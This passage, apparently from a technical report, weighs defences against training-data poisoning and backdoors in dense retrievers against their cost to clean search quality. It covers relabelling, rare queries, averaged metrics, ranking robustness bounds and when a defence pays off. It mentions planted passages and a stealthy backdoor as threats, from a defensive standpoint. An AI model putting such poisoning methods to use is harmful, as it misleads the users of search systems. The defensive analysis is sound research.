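| Relabel them as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.591 |

Deleting every affected pair removed about half of the training data but lowered the mean score by only 0.002. A retriever can therefore do without many of its training pairs, at least when those pairs contain errors. Relabelling the pairs instead raised the mean by 0.007, and by 0.014 with a larger retriever built on Qwen2.5-7B.

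Discarding whole datasets can also improve search quality. In the same study, cutting a collection of 1.6 million pairs to the 680,000 used above raised mean nDCG@10 on 14 BEIR datasets from 0.519 to 0.529. Thakur and colleagues chose which datasets to keep partly based on BEIR scores, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

These errors were accidental, and an attacker might exploit the correction by planting a passage that seems to answer the query, which a language model could then relabel as relevant. Even so, the experiment shows that a narrow correction to training data can improve clean search quality, whereas deleting whole pairs slightly reduces it.

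### Uncommon queries

Dense retrievers do badly on rare subjects even without a defence. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) used a database of facts to write simple questions about people, places and works, then counted how often the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer.

| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
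| All the new questions | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [person] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |

When some of the questions were grouped by how many Wikipedia links point to their subject, DPR did well on the most common subjects and much worse on rarer ones. BM25's performance depended less on how common the subject was. DPR generally did better on subjects that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones. This supports the premise that a retriever needs examples of rare subjects.

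Fine-tuning DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions raised its accuracy on such questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, even though the names in the training and test questions shared no words. Training on that type of question was enough, without an example of every person. A defence that weakened a few examples of a common question type might therefore do little damage, while one that suppressed most examples of a rare type could do much more. The fine-tuning also lowered DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

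Clipping with noise would plausibly hurt uncommon queries most, but no retrieval experiment has confirmed this. None of the defence experiments described here breaks down clean ranking quality by how common the query is. The closest evidence comes from Carranza and colleagues, who trained a retriever with DP-SGD and found that the damage varied between datasets and was far greater for multi-document questions than for duplicate questions.

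Those queries may also be the easiest to poison. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. With 500,000 training examples, the limit would be around 5,000 for a case that needs 100 clean examples and around 50 for one that needs 10,000. The conjecture is about learning in general and was not stated for ranking. If it holds for retrievers, the hardest queries, which have the most to lose from a crude defence, would also benefit most from a good one.

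Operators may be able to improve retrieval of rare subjects after training. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) estimates which subjects a retriever is likely to miss and uses the indexing step to make them easier to find. An operator could try this with a retriever that has lost quality because of a training defence.

### Losses hidden by an average

nDCG@10 is usually averaged over all queries, so a severe loss on a few of them can look small. Suppose a defence lowers nDCG@10 from 0.40 to 0.10 on the rarest 5% of queries and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by only 0.015. If the defence instead raises nDCG@10 by 0.02 on the other 95%, the average rises by 0.004 despite the loss on rare queries.

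Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar pattern in a language model that predicts the next word. The private model was correct just over 18% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary model, but it used a smaller vocabulary. It did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies, but this hardly affected overall accuracy because common words account for most correct predictions.

A retriever can also fail on one type of query despite a good average score. Li and colleagues (2026) found that ReasonEmbed had a slightly higher mean nDCG@10 on BEIR than Contriever. But after they adjusted for differences between datasets, ReasonEmbed scored only 0.002 on how-to queries, compared with 0.262 for BM25. These queries made up 6.4% of the total. ReasonEmbed is a specialised retriever, not a defence, but a defence could cause a similar failure without changing the mean much.

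*Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reviews measures that give more weight to queries with poor results, including the geometric mean and scores for the lowest-scoring quarter of queries. If five queries all score 0.5, their ordinary and geometric means are both 0.5. If four score 0.6 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary mean is still 0.5 but the geometric mean falls to 0.42.

Experimenters can also compare each query's score with and without the defence. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) does this for systems that combine dense retrieval with keyword search, a combination that can also serve as a defence. Earlier work had found that combining ranked lists improves results for most queries but harms them for a minority. *The Fusion Tax* measures each query's loss against the better of the two methods and against dense retrieval alone, because comparing only with a weak keyword search would make some losses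 look like gains.

### What ranking theory proves

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, proved a result about linear rankers, which multiply each feature of a document by a weight and add up the results. If $d$ is the list of features, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the score is $f(d)=w\cdot d+b$. When an author edits the document and changes its features by $v$, the score satisfies

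$$|f(d+v)-f(d)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

If the weight vector has length 4 and the edit has length 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.4. Regularisation, which penalises long weight vectors during training, lowers this limit. Goren and colleagues conclude that stronger regularisation makes rankings more stable, other things being equal.

The result depends on other things being equal. Halving every weight halves the effect of an edit, but it also halves the gaps between documents' scores, so the ranking responds to edits exactly as before. To make the ranking more stable, regularisation has to reduce the effect of edits by a larger factor than it reduces the gaps. The result also applies only to edited documents, a linear score and a fixed query, and it does not show whether the stable ranking is good.

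Goren and colleagues tested ranking quality separately, using documents that students had repeatedly edited to rank higher in a competition. Stronger regularisation went with more stable and more accurate rankings for both a linear ranker and one built from decision trees. The linear ranker was slightly more accurate and also more stable, with its top document changing between rounds about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the tree-based ranker.

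On a larger web collection, the linear ranker's accuracy rose and then fell as regularisation became stronger, so the expected trade-off appeared only beyond a certain strength. Moderate regularisation kept the ranker from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but too much made it too simple to rank well.

The division of ranking error that Liu and colleagues used for rerankers bears more directly on the supposed trade-off. The error under a synonym attack is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error:

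$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The error under attack is the natural error, which exists without an attack, plus the boundary error, which an attacker can add. If the natural error is 10% and the boundary error is 30%, the total is 40%. A defence that cuts the boundary error to 10% without changing the natural error lowers the total to 20%. This equation doesn't require one error to rise when the other falls. The PIAT method, for example, reduced attack success while slightly improving clean rankings.

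At the extreme, protection must still reduce search quality. A ranker that ignored document text would be immune to edits but useless for search. The practical question is how close current systems are to the point where more protection has to reduce quality.

In a 2025 study of dense retrievers, Liu and colleagues tried to find the point at which making a model more robust starts to reduce its ordinary ranking quality. They trained the same model on the same data in several ways and drew a curve through the best combinations of the two, along which improving one means giving up some of the other. Most of the common training methods fell short of the curve, so a developer using them could still improve both. The curve depends on the methods tested, and a new method could move it.

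More training data and larger models can also improve both robustness and ordinary search quality, though extra data helped robustness more and larger models helped ordinary quality more. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both by 10% in a retriever with seven billion parameters would take a model of about 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. A better training method would need far fewer resources. When SimLM received extra training on misleading documents, its average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002, although the protection was also small.

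Training a retriever to have a trait that robust models share doesn't necessarily make it more robust. On MS MARCO, Li and colleagues found that retrievers whose document vectors pointed in more varied directions were harder to poison, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. But when they trained a model to spread out its vectors, they found no consistent gain in robustness.

### When a defence is worth running

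Even a defence that lowers search quality can be worthwhile if attacks are common or harmful enough. Let $c$ be the nDCG@10 it loses without an attack, $b$ the nDCG@10 it saves under one, and $p$ the share of queries that arrive during an attack. The expected saving is $pb$ and the expected cost is $(1-p)c$, so the defence pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+b}$$

In an invented example, a defence lowers a search quality score by 0.02 when there is no attack and raises it by 0.10 during one. The defence improves the expected score if the probability of an attack exceeds $0.02/0.12$, or one in six. The 0.10 is the difference between the defended and undefended systems during the same attack, so it already includes any damage the defence does then.

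The threshold changes greatly with the kind of attack and with what the operator counts as harm:

| Situation | Cost without an attack | Saving under attack | Chance of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Operator counts rare queries more heavily, doubling the cost | 0.04 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Operator also counts the harm from planted documents | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6% |
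| Attack affects only one query in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | Over 99% |

The third row adds a penalty for harmful documents, because nDCG subtracts nothing for them. Suppose the operator considers showing a planted document as bad as losing 0.50 of nDCG@10 on that query, and the defence cuts the share of queries with a planted document from 60% to 20%. The lower share adds $0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.20$ to the saving.

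In the last row, the defence saves 0.10 on each affected query but almost nothing when averaged over all queries. Judged by nDCG alone, stopping an attack on a single medical question would hardly ever be worthwhile. To bring the threshold back to one in six, the operator would have to treat each successful attack as about 100 times as bad as a completely failed search. That may be reasonable if the planted document gives a dangerous dose.

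The calculation also changes if the operator can switch the defence on after detecting an attack. Suppose a detector responds in time to protect 80% of the queries that arrive during attacks, but false alarms switch the defence on for 5% of other queries. In the original example, the expected loss falls to $(1-p)\times 0.001$ and the expected gain to $p \times 0.08$. Switching the defence on only when the detector signals an attack is then worthwhile if the chance of attack exceeds about 1.2%. Leaving it on permanently is better only above about 49%, or about 24% if the operator also counts the harm from planted documents, because each attack the detector misses then matters more.

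An operator can switch on a search-time filter quickly, but gradient shaping requires retraining the model and encoding the corpus again, unless the operator has already prepared a second retriever and its index. The operator may also detect a backdoor too late if it barely changes accuracy on clean queries, as with the one Long and colleagues built. The operator therefore has to estimate, before training begins, the chance that the training data contains poison and that users will send queries with the trigger.
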